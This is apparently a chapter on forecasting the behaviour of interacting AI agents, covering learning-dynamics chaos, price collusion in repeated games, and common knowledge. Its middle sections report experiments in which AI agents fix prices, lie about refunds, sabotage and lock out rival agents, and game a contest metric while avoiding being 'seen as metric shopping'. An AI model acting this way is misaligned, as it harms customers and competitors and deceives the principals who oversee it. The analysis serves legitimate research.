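Suppose the bakery's agent has a reserve of 6,000 dollars and overspends by 100 dollars a day. A month's trial ends with 3,000 dollars left and nothing obviously wrong. On day 60 the money runs out, and the agent has to choose between asking for more, delaying payment to the mill and buying worse flour. The trial provides no evidence of which it will choose. A longer trial would, but a long run can create many other unfamiliar situations, such as a supplier losing patience or the agent filling its file of notes with its own mistakes.

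Rare failures are also hard to detect by testing. An agent that fails one run in a hundred still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If each trial takes a month, running them one after another takes 25 years. The owner could run them all at once in a simulation, but the simulation would have to match the real mill for a month, and its errors will compound too.

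### Agents that learn from each other

In the cases so far, the agent's surroundings did not change while it worked. When other agents learn from what it does, its own actions change its surroundings.

Economists have a standard formula for how players learn in a repeated game. Each player keeps a score for each possible move. After every round, all the old scores shrink a little, and each move's score rises by what that move would have earned against the other player. The player then favours moves with high scores. For move i at time t,

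Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) × Qᵢ(t) + payoffᵢ(t)

xᵢ(t) = e^(βQᵢ(t)) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ(t))

where Q is the score and x is the probability of choosing the move. The number α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours the better score.

Suppose the bakery's agent scores a low offer at 2 and a high one at 1, with α at 0.1 and β at 1. It makes the low offer 73 per cent of the time. The next week, a low offer would have earned 0 and a high one 3. The scores become 1.8 and 3.9, and the probability of a low offer drops to 11 per cent. If β were 0.1, the same week would have lowered it only from 52 to 45 per cent. The restaurant chain's agent is adjusting to the bakery's offers in the same way, so each agent is learning to beat a policy that the other is about to change.

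### Overshooting and chaos

Traffic offers a simpler case with a single number to follow. Drivers choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as it fills. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road, and b the share at which both roads are equally quick. If the drivers all learn by a rule of this kind, the next day's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x − b)))

where a grows with both the number of drivers and the speed at which they learn. Suppose b is 60 per cent and the share starts at 50. When a is 2, the share goes to 55, 57 and 59 per cent and settles at 60. When a is 10, it goes to 73, 42, 81 and 34. The drivers overreact to yesterday's traffic, all at the same time.

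If a is larger still, the share typically becomes *chaotic*. The rule contains no randomness, so someone who knew today's share exactly could calculate the share on every future day. But two almost identical starting shares lead to quite different futures, because the gap between them grows exponentially until it is as large as the whole range over which the share varies.

This puts a harsh limit on forecasts. With a growth rate of 0.1 per step, an initial error of one in a million grows to full size after

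ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 ≈ 138 steps

Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ln(1,000) / 0.1, or about 69 steps. To double the length of the original forecast, the forecaster would have to measure a million times more accurately.

Less specific predictions can still be accurate. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) point out in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that averages over time can converge even when day-to-day behaviour is chaotic. A road planner might predict the year's average traffic very well but be unable to predict the traffic next Tuesday.

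### How common chaos is

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked for chaos in games not designed to produce it. They randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player, and had both players learn by the scoring rule above. They varied how opposed the players' interests were, from games where one player's gain was exactly the other's loss to games where the two payoffs were unrelated.

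In some games both players settled on fixed policies, in others they cycled, and over a large range of settings they never settled. Learning was stable when the players' interests were almost directly opposed and their memories were short, and unstable when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. In the most complicated cases, a player would ignore a move for a long time, with the probability of choosing it as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly play it often. Payoffs had quiet periods broken by bursts of large changes, much as prices do in financial markets.

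Some of the games studied ran through a complicated pattern for a long time and then abruptly settled, so even a long record could mislead a forecaster. An observer could learn a simple cycle by watching it, but Galla and Farmer argue that the most complex patterns have so many dimensions that neither an observer nor the players could learn them from any reasonable amount of data.

Andrade and colleagues proved a more general result about a closely related rule, in which a move's share grows in proportion to how much better than average it does. With the right table of payoffs, this rule can approximate essentially any smoothly changing system as closely as one likes, so a complete theory of how learning players behave would also have to cover nearly every such system. They built one game in which the players' policies follow the Lorenz system, the simplified weather model behind the phrase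 "butterfly effect".

Andrade and colleagues chose the payoffs to get the behaviour they wanted, so the theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary market behaves like the weather. The random games are better evidence of what is typical, although random payoffs don't closely resemble those in a flour market either.

### What restores stability

Earlier studies had found that when all agents deal with one another, the range of stable settings seemed to vanish as the group grew. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, studied agents that deal only with their neighbours in a network, and found that stability depended on the number of neighbours and not on the size of the group. In their theory, a thousand agents with four neighbours each are as stable as five agents that all deal with one another. The result is an average over random games,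 holds exactly only when each agent has a huge number of possible moves, and assumes that every agent has the same number of neighbours. Their simulations of smaller games agreed with it.

Exploration also restores stability. If agents try their less promising moves more often, they react less sharply to one another and their policies eventually settle. Agents that explore a great deal, though, settle on choosing almost at random, so their long-run policies are easy to predict but of little use to their principals.

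The effect of memory is less clear. Galla and Farmer found that short memories made learning more stable. In *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024) found the opposite in a game where many agents each choose between two options. Long memories helped those agents settle, while overreacting to recent rewards led to cycles or chaos.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the learning rules combine past payoffs. Galla and Farmer's players add them up, so a move that earns 1 every round ends with a score of 10 if α is 0.1, and 100 if α is 0.01. A player with a longer memory (a smaller α) therefore also reacts more strongly to small differences between moves. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' model, players average past payoffs, so the score is 1 in both cases and a longer memory only smooths out the noise. A forecaster would therefore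 need to know how agents combine past payoffs as well as how long their memories are.

Agents' behaviour can also be unpredictable even if it eventually settles down. In the game of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, a small change in the starting point or in who affects whom could make the agents settle into a completely different state, and nobody could say beforehand which agents would end up better off.

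Adjusting how fast agents learn, a plausible remedy for chaos, does not eliminate it, at least in large groups. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) modelled drivers on two roads who learned slowly when one road was clearly better and quickly when the two looked alike. They proved that there are still infinitely many starting points for which the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again. Those points could be a tiny share of all possible ones, so the theorem does not establish how often real drivers would encounter this chaos.

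### Agents whose weights do not change

The players in these theorems update their scores by a fixed formula. A deployed language model usually doesn't learn this way, because its weights (its learned numbers) stay the same until the developer changes them. But its context, the text it receives with each request, does change, and so do any notes it keeps between sessions. An agent that reads "the mill refused 410 yesterday" may well offer more today. Past results therefore still affect later actions, and this kind of feedback makes cycles and chaos possible.

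The theorems don't carry over directly to language models, however, because nobody can write a model's response to a month of notes as a short formula. Many runs are also too short for chaos to matter. At a growth rate of 0.1 per step, an error of one in a million grows to only about seven in a million after 20 deals.

Existing experiments give some reason for optimism. In Flint and colleagues' word-matching game, a table of responses was enough to predict which word most groups of fixed-weight agents would settle on. But those agents gained by agreeing, unlike two buyers competing for the last ten tonnes of flour. An agent that keeps a year of notes also has far too many possible memories to list in a table.

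The theorems also leave out the random draw behind each word a language model writes, which can make two runs with identical starting points diverge within a sentence, even without chaos. To tell the two effects apart, an owner could run the same simulated month many times and change one early price by a cent in half of the runs. If the changed runs differ from the unchanged ones no more than the unchanged ones differ from each other, the random draws alone are enough to make the runs diverge, and measuring the market more accurately would not improve the forecast.

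## Self-interested strategy: agents that respond to incentives and to each other

A player who learns by keeping scores considers only which moves would have worked well in the past. An agent can also look ahead and set today's price to influence what a competitor charges tomorrow. To predict such an agent, a forecaster has to know what it wants and how it expects others to respond.

### Self-interest without feelings

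An agent is *self-interested* if it pursues its own assigned or learned goal, regardless of how that affects the goals of others. The term doesn't imply greed or any other feeling. A shelter's agent that outbids every other shelter in town for leftover bread is self-interested in this sense, even though the bread goes to hungry people.

An agent's assigned goal is the one in its principal's instructions. Its learned goal comes from training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The two can differ, as they did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be solving test problems.

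Principals usually want self-interested agents. A bakery would overpay for flour if its buying agent cared as much about the restaurant chain's costs as about the bakery's. But agents that serve their own principals faithfully can leave all those principals worse off.

### Two loyal agents and two poorer owners

Suppose two bakeries on the same street let agents set the price of a loaf, which costs 2 dollars to make. Each week, a bakery sells

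100 × (14 − 2 × its own price + the other bakery's price)

loaves. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a demand formula of this form. To keep things simple, each agent can charge either 6 or 8 dollars.

If both bakeries charge 8 dollars a loaf, each sells 600 loaves and makes 6 dollars on each loaf, for a profit of 3,600 dollars. If one cuts its price to 6, it sells 1,000 loaves and makes 4,000 dollars, while the other, still charging 8, sells 400 loaves and makes 2,400. If both charge 6, each sells 800 loaves and makes 3,200.

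| | Second bakery charges 8 | Second bakery charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First bakery charges 8 | 3,600, 3,600 | 2,400, 4,000 |
| First bakery charges 6 | 4,000, 2,400 | 3,200, 3,200 |

An agent earns more by charging 6 whatever the other charges, so both charge 6, and each owner makes 400 dollars less than she would if both charged 8. Neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed. An owner who switched to an agent that charges 8 would earn even less, only 2,400 dollars, if her competitor still charged 6.

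This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, like the one Alice and Bob faced. Each player always does better by defecting (here, charging 6), but all of them do worse when everyone defects than when everyone cooperates. If the agents meet only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 6, and this remains the equilibrium even if they can choose any price.

The bakeries' customers benefit from this result because they pay 2 dollars less per loaf. For the bakeries' agents, escaping the dilemma would mean forming a cartel, which would keep the price high. In other cases, such as when fishing agents share a lake, people generally want the agents to escape the dilemma, since otherwise the fish run out.

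### How repetition makes cooperation stable

Bakeries set prices every week, so each agent can respond to the other's past prices. Suppose both agents follow a policy called *grim trigger*, under which each charges 8 as long as both charged 8 last week, and otherwise charges 6 forever.

Whether this holds depends on how much the agents care about the future. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value an agent puts on a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. If δ is 0.9, next week's dollar is worth 90 cents today and a dollar the week after is worth 81. An agent that keeps charging 8 earns 3,600 every week, while one that cuts its price earns 4,000 once and 3,200 a week from then on. Keeping the price up pays at least as well if

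3,600 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4,000 + 3,200 × δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (4,000 − 3,600) / (4,000 − 3,200) = ½

Put another way, cheating gains 400 dollars once and loses 400 every week afterwards. With δ at 0.9, those losses are worth 3,600 dollars today, so cheating is a bad idea. With δ at 0.2 they are worth only 100. (An agent free to choose any price would cheat by charging 6.50, which earns 4,050 and raises the threshold slightly, to 0.53.)

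This works even if the agents exchange no messages. The same threat that stops a fisher from emptying a lake also stops a baker from cutting prices. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high only by watching and responding to one another.

Patience makes the high price possible but not certain. Two very patient agents would also be in equilibrium if they charged 6 dollars every week, or if they charged 7 dollars, which requires a δ of only ¼. The *folk theorem*, a standard result about repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes. So, as in the driving game, knowing the agents' goals is not enough to predict the price.

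Some conditions make collusion harder. If both agents know which week is the last, neither has a reason to avoid cutting its price that week, because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to avoid price cuts in the week before, and so on back to the first week. Collusion is also harder when an agent cannot see its competitor's prices, because it cannot reliably punish a price cut.

Cheating is more tempting when there are more sellers. Suppose n sellers offer identical goods and customers always buy the cheapest. Each seller gets 1/n of the profit by keeping to the high price. By slightly undercutting the others, it could take all of the profit for one week, but competition would then leave no profit for anyone. Collusion therefore requires a discount factor δ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.875 for eight.

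### From Q-learning to language models

Researchers first found this kind of collusion in much simpler programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in each situation. Nobody told the programs to collude, but after long practice they kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts for several rounds, less severely each round.

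Sceptics doubted that this would matter in real markets, because Q-learning programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. But Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

Language models do not need that long practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices, its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

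The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. One version warned against actions that would undermine profitability. Another suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Prices were high with both versions but much higher with the first, where profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model.

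Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much. Deleting the notes can't explain both changes, since the researchers deleted them in both cases.

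Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of each of several products to supply, and they specialised in different products.

Keppo and colleagues tested how robust such collusion is, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights. They varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

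| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
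| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results go in the direction the theory predicts. Patience raises prices, while differences in patience, missing data and having many sellers lower them. The jump with three agents partly reflects the table's baseline, the competitive price, which falls when a seller is added. The theory predicts the size of these effects less reliably. Under grim trigger, a patient bakery paired with a short-sighted one should charge the competitive price, but the mixed pair of agents stayed 10 per cent above it.

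Differences between agents do not always prevent collusion. In the pair of unequal models, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so the difference may even have helped them coordinate.

### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a similar market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

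Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence than an agreed minimum. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, because they would keep undercutting each other until nobody could go lower. Collusion would keep the price further above cost, but Anthropic does not report that margin for the agents without a channel. Keppo and colleagues call an outcome collusion only if the price is both stable and raised. Their agents did not sustain collusion when there were five sellers and no messages.

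A ban on private messages would therefore have stopped the explicit agreements in Anthropic's game, but it might not have lowered prices. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, two agents kept prices high with no communication beyond seeing each other's prices.

### Three agents and one program

The pricing agents could all profit from cooperating, but Anthropic's other experiment, inspired by something it had seen in real use, gave agents goals that could not all be achieved. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

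Every model it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and, although nobody had told it to fight, began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. Agents locked one another out of the system, wrote software that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised their own code so that the others would leave it alone.

Fighting is not always the best choice here, unlike cutting the price in the bakeries' dilemma. If all three agents keep replacing one another's work, the program is useless and none of them succeeds. One agent running Mythos Preview recognised this when it considered locking the others out. It thought a lockout might harm "real colleagues", but worried that an endless conflict would leave the program unusable.

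Anthropic sorted the endings into three groups. A run ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a way to stop. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

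This is a large improvement, but it does not mean that restraint increased along with capability. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out before making peace, and in some runs they ended the conflict by force, reversed what they had done and then agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster. The Mythos 5 figures could usually have been used to predict how a run ended, but not necessarily what happened in the first hour.

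A truce also may not give the principals what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the two losers gave up the tasks their instructions had set. No human had agreed to let a contest decide, though the result was probably better than a broken program.

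### Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in *Vending-Bench Arena*, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, can cooperate and cheat. They each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices, handle complaints and can write to their competitors. A reference page titled *Andon Labs* quotes instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

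In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena and wrote in its private reasoning, "my pricing coordination worked". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites this as an example of collusion that nobody had requested. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these models, between them, fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

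Anthropic traced part of this to training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on withstanding hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model did worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* that the two changes are connected, because a model that gets no practice with dishonest agents will be easier to cheat.

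The missing training may not explain the whole decline. When Andon Labs had Opus 4.8 reason less before acting, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The company suspects that long reasoning filled up the model's working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot more. The two models may also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training.

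Removing the training also did not end the price-fixing. Anderson writes that the bad behaviours disappeared in Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs still found cartels, only fewer. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to a competitor's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price, much as in grim trigger.

More of the earlier behaviour returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. The model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also lied to a supplier, saying that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

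In the next Arena test, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Anyone who assumed these agents would stay loyal to a cartel would have predicted their behaviour well only for the first week of the year.

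Anderson expects more of this if developers train agents to compete with one another. Such training could reward threats and exploitation. Teaching agents to resist manipulation might also make them more likely to keep their current goal and harder to correct.

### Strategy or imitation

Researchers can read these experiments in two ways. The agents may be acting strategically, which means they pursue profit or a finished task, work out how others will respond and choose accordingly. Or they may be following their instructions literally and filling in the rest by imitating people. Language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about business, including textbooks on price wars and court cases about cartels, so an agent told to maximise profit might produce what a ruthless manager would write next, without calculating anything.

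Both readings predict that two profit-maximising agents will often keep prices high. They differ on what happens when somebody changes the situation.

| Change | Strategic agent | Literal or imitating agent |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same goal and payoffs | Same behaviour | Behaviour may change |
| New payoffs, same wording | Behaviour changes to suit them | Little change, unless the new situation resembles a familiar one |
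| A known final round | More cheating near the end | No particular reason to cheat then |
| Same game, with no words about prices or business | Same behaviour | Business habits disappear |

Imitation better explains the results of the wording experiments. Fish and colleagues changed only a few lines of the instructions, and prices changed a lot. The second version also said that lower prices sell more, but agents given the first version knew this too when asked. Some pairs given the first version even charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces both sellers' profits, so no competent cartel would choose it.

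The agents' punishments also look too weak to be a calculated threat. With the first version, when one agent cut its price by a dollar, the other cut its own by about 10 cents in the next round, on average. Suppose the bakeries' agents reacted like this, and one lowered its price from 8 dollars to 6 and kept it there. The other would gradually lower its price to about 7.60 dollars, and the first agent would earn 3,840 dollars a week, up from 3,600. A strategic agent that understood its competitor would therefore cut its price and keep it low. This calculation uses an average reaction from a different market, and the agents might have reacted more sharply to a large cut. Still, the agents may have kept prices high because their own notes warned of price wars, whether or not a price war was likely.

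The agents' response to changes in the market favours the strategic reading. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell almost to the competitive level as the number of patient sellers rose to five, as they should if agents respond to the temptation to undercut. The evidence on patience is more ambiguous because they set it through the instructions, and an agent that imitates people would also write differently about "long-run profit" than about profit today. Keppo and colleagues say that their experiments do not identify how the agents arrive at collusion, and argue that high prices harm customers either way.

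Literal obedience alone cannot explain the Arena results. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had the same job there, but only one of them lied about refunds, so the difference must come from the models. It could be a learned goal or a learned style of doing business. The broken agreements don't show which, since people in real cartels cheat too. It would help to know when the agents broke them. The Arena lasts a year and the agents know it, so strategic agents should cheat more towards December, when others have little time left to punish them.

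The migration experiment does not fit the simplest version of either reading, because the Mythos 5 agents that lost the contest conceded. An agent that cared only about its assigned language, or that followed its order to the letter, would not concede while it still had a way to win. The winner searched for a measure that would merely look fair. This is the clearest example of strategy in any of these experiments, because the agent chose the measure to influence what the others would believe. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 seldom considered the other agents' goals, and Anthropic blames this for their endless escalation. How strategic agents are may therefore depend on the model.

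The precautions a principal needs depend on which reading is right. If agents mostly follow and imitate, carefully worded instructions should do much to prevent collusion, and Keppo and colleagues did find that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid it. If agents are strategic, instructions will do less as long as collusion stays profitable. Asking an agent whether it would collude does not replace testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although agents built on an earlier version of GPT-4 had kept prices high in the group's own experiments.

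The question may also matter in law. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* points out that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an agent in the traditional sense, and hard to tell an agreement between agents from parallel behaviour. Firms may not be able to rely on that as a defence. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, in a 2026 statement quoted by Fish and colleagues.

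The agents in Vending-Bench may also have been knowingly playing a game. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. Before joining one cartel, it considered whether anyone would report it, noted that the simulation had no rule against coordinating prices, and went ahead. In another case it declined because it judged collusion "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

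If Opus 4.8 fixed prices because it believed the customers were imaginary, the Arena is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop. If it did so because it expected no punishment, it might do the same in a real shop with lax supervision. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* quotes an Andon Labs founder who doubts the comparison with a person playing a video game, because it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

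## Uncertain knowledge: what agents do not know, and what people do not know about them

The two bakeries' pricing agents could calculate their best moves because each knew the other's costs, profits and options. Real agents usually have to guess some of these, and may even have to guess whether their customers exist. An agent's policy then depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, so a forecaster needs to know both.

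### What a buyer can be unsure of

Suppose the bakery's agent and the restaurant chain's agent again want the mill's last ten tonnes of flour. The bakery's agent may not know whether the mill expects another delivery, which is uncertainty about the world. It may also not know how badly the chain needs flour, which is uncertainty about another agent's goals, or whether the chain's agent thinks the bakery is desperate, which is uncertainty about another agent's beliefs.

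Beliefs about other agents' beliefs can continue indefinitely. The bakery's best offer depends on what the chain will offer, which depends on what the chain's agent expects the bakery to offer, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for game theory's slow progress on such problems. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. With ten buyers, each has nine expectations about what the others want, 81 about what the others expect, and 729 at the next level.

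Harsanyi avoided the regress by giving each player a *type*, which covers everything private about that player, including their payoffs and beliefs. Before the game starts, an imaginary lottery assigns the types. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only their own type.

For example, two flour buyers might each be either short of flour or well stocked. Both depend on the same harvest, so they tend to run short at the same time.

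| | Chain is short | Chain is well stocked |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery is short | 40% | 10% |
| Bakery is well stocked | 10% | 40% |

If the bakery is short, its agent concludes that the chain is short too with probability 40/50, or 80 per cent. It can also work out what the chain's agent believes about the bakery. There is an 80 per cent chance that the chain is short, in which case the chain's agent puts the bakery's chance of being short at 80 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that the chain is well stocked, in which case the chain's agent puts it at 20 per cent. Each further level of beliefs about beliefs can be calculated from the same four numbers.

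These beliefs can change what an agent does. Suppose flour is worth 460 dollars a tonne to a buyer that is short and 430 to one that is well stocked. Each offers either 410 or 440, the higher offer wins, and the mill tosses a coin if they tie. A well-stocked buyer never offers 440, since it would lose money. For a buyer that is short, let q be the chance that the other offers 440. Its average gain per tonne is then

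20 − 10q from offering 440, and 25 − 25q from offering 410

so it should offer 440 if q is above one third. In one equilibrium, buyers offer 440 when they are short and 410 when they are not. A buyer that is short then puts q at 80 per cent and gains 12 on average by offering 440, against 5 by offering 410. If shortages rarely coincided and q were only 20 per cent, it would do better to offer 410, although it needs the flour just as badly. (As so often, there is another equilibrium, in which everyone offers 410.)

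Types can also represent uncertainty about what an agent can do. If nobody knows whether the chain's agent has permission to offer 440, the modeller can include a type that would get an extremely low payoff from making that offer. Harsanyi points out that an agent of this type behaves exactly like one that cannot make the offer.

In its simplest form, this method requires the players to agree on the odds of the lottery. Harsanyi later extended it to players whose beliefs are inconsistent with each other. That extension may matter for agents from different developers, which have no obvious reason to start from the same odds.

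The modeller also has to think of the right types. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed there was a second check on their answers. A forecaster who had defined types only by the agents' goals would have had no type that matched them, and more calculation would not have fixed that.

### A hundred confirmations

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which even a long finite chain of this kind is not nearly as good as an endless one.

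In a version with flour, two bakeries can share a truckload from a distant mill. If both order during a sale at the mill, each gains 100 dollars. A bakery that orders alone, or when there is no sale, loses 200 dollars. A bakery that buys locally neither gains nor loses. The chance of a sale is 49 per cent, as in the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

Only the first bakery can see whether there is a sale. If there is, its computer automatically e-mails the second bakery, whose computer automatically confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, so the computers send about 100 messages on average during a sale.

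Suppose the second bakery has received nothing. Either there is no sale, which has a probability of 0.51, or there is a sale and the first message went missing, which has a probability of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. The bakery is about 99 per cent sure that there is no sale, so it does not order.

Now suppose the first bakery has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its own message got lost (1 per cent) or the reply did (99 per cent of 1 per cent). The former is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, and in that case the second bakery will not order. Even if the second bakery would certainly order in the other case, ordering would bring the first bakery an average of

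0.4975 × 100 − 0.5025 × 200 ≈ −51 dollars

so it buys locally. The second bakery faces the same odds if it has received one message and had no answer to its reply, because the first bakery may never have seen that reply and would then not order. The argument repeats at every later step. However many messages get through, neither bakery orders, although both know about the sale and each knows that the other knows.

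If the sale were common knowledge, ordering together would be an equilibrium and each bakery could make 100 dollars. A forecaster who treated a hundred confirmations as common knowledge could therefore predict the opposite of what two perfectly rational agents would do.

Real buyers would probably not hold back after fifty confirmations. The argument that they would requires each agent to reason through every step and to be sure that the other does too. If the first bakery expects the second to order after ten messages, it should order as well once it has enough confirmations. So a forecaster would need to know how far each agent reasons and how far it thinks the other reasons.

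*Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's result does not depend on the rigid exchange of messages. It also holds when the timing is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

But in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator can restore cooperation by informing both players instead of leaving one to tell the other. Suppose the distant mill e-mails each bakery about the sale, each e-mail has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and nobody confirms receipt. A bakery that gets the e-mail is 99 per cent sure that the other did too. If both order whenever they get one, ordering is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 97 dollars on average. With these payoffs, ordering remains worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of messages go missing.

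The bakeries can safely order here, even though they know less about each other than they would after ten confirmations. Posting a notice that all the agents can see may be a better way to coordinate them than having them acknowledge each other's messages.

### Forecasts that provoke their own failure

Agents that want opposite things have no reason to be honest with each other, so communication doesn't help and they have to learn about each other by watching. But Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs never learn to predict each other, whatever method they use.

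In the game *matching pennies*, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If the loser pays a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. In that equilibrium, neither can predict the other's next choice, but each can correctly predict the odds.

Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads, and a milk shake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips if A shows tails and B shows heads. Each player knows how much they like each snack, but not how much the other player likes it.

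A and B play once a day. For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, so A expects tails on day eleven and chooses tails to match. But if B is also a good predictor, B foresees that A will act on this forecast and makes it wrong by showing heads.

This problem arises with every pair of definite choices, because one player always loses and would have switched if they had predicted the other correctly. For both players to predict well, at least one must choose at random.

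A perfectly rational player chooses at random only between options that are exactly equally good. Suppose A and B each show one side of a coin, and B wins if the sides differ. Losing is worth −1 to B and winning is worth 1, or 1.1 if B wins with heads. B is then indifferent only if it expects A to show heads with a probability of exactly 21/41, or about 51.22 per cent. If B expects 51 per cent, heads is better by less than a hundredth of a point, and B shows heads for certain.

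B's forecast has no chance of landing on the exact figure that would make B indifferent. The forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the record of play. After ten days there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible records, so there are at most that many possible forecasts. Each would make B indifferent only for an infinitely thin slice of the tastes B might have. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they fall in one of these slices is zero. The same is true after any number of days.

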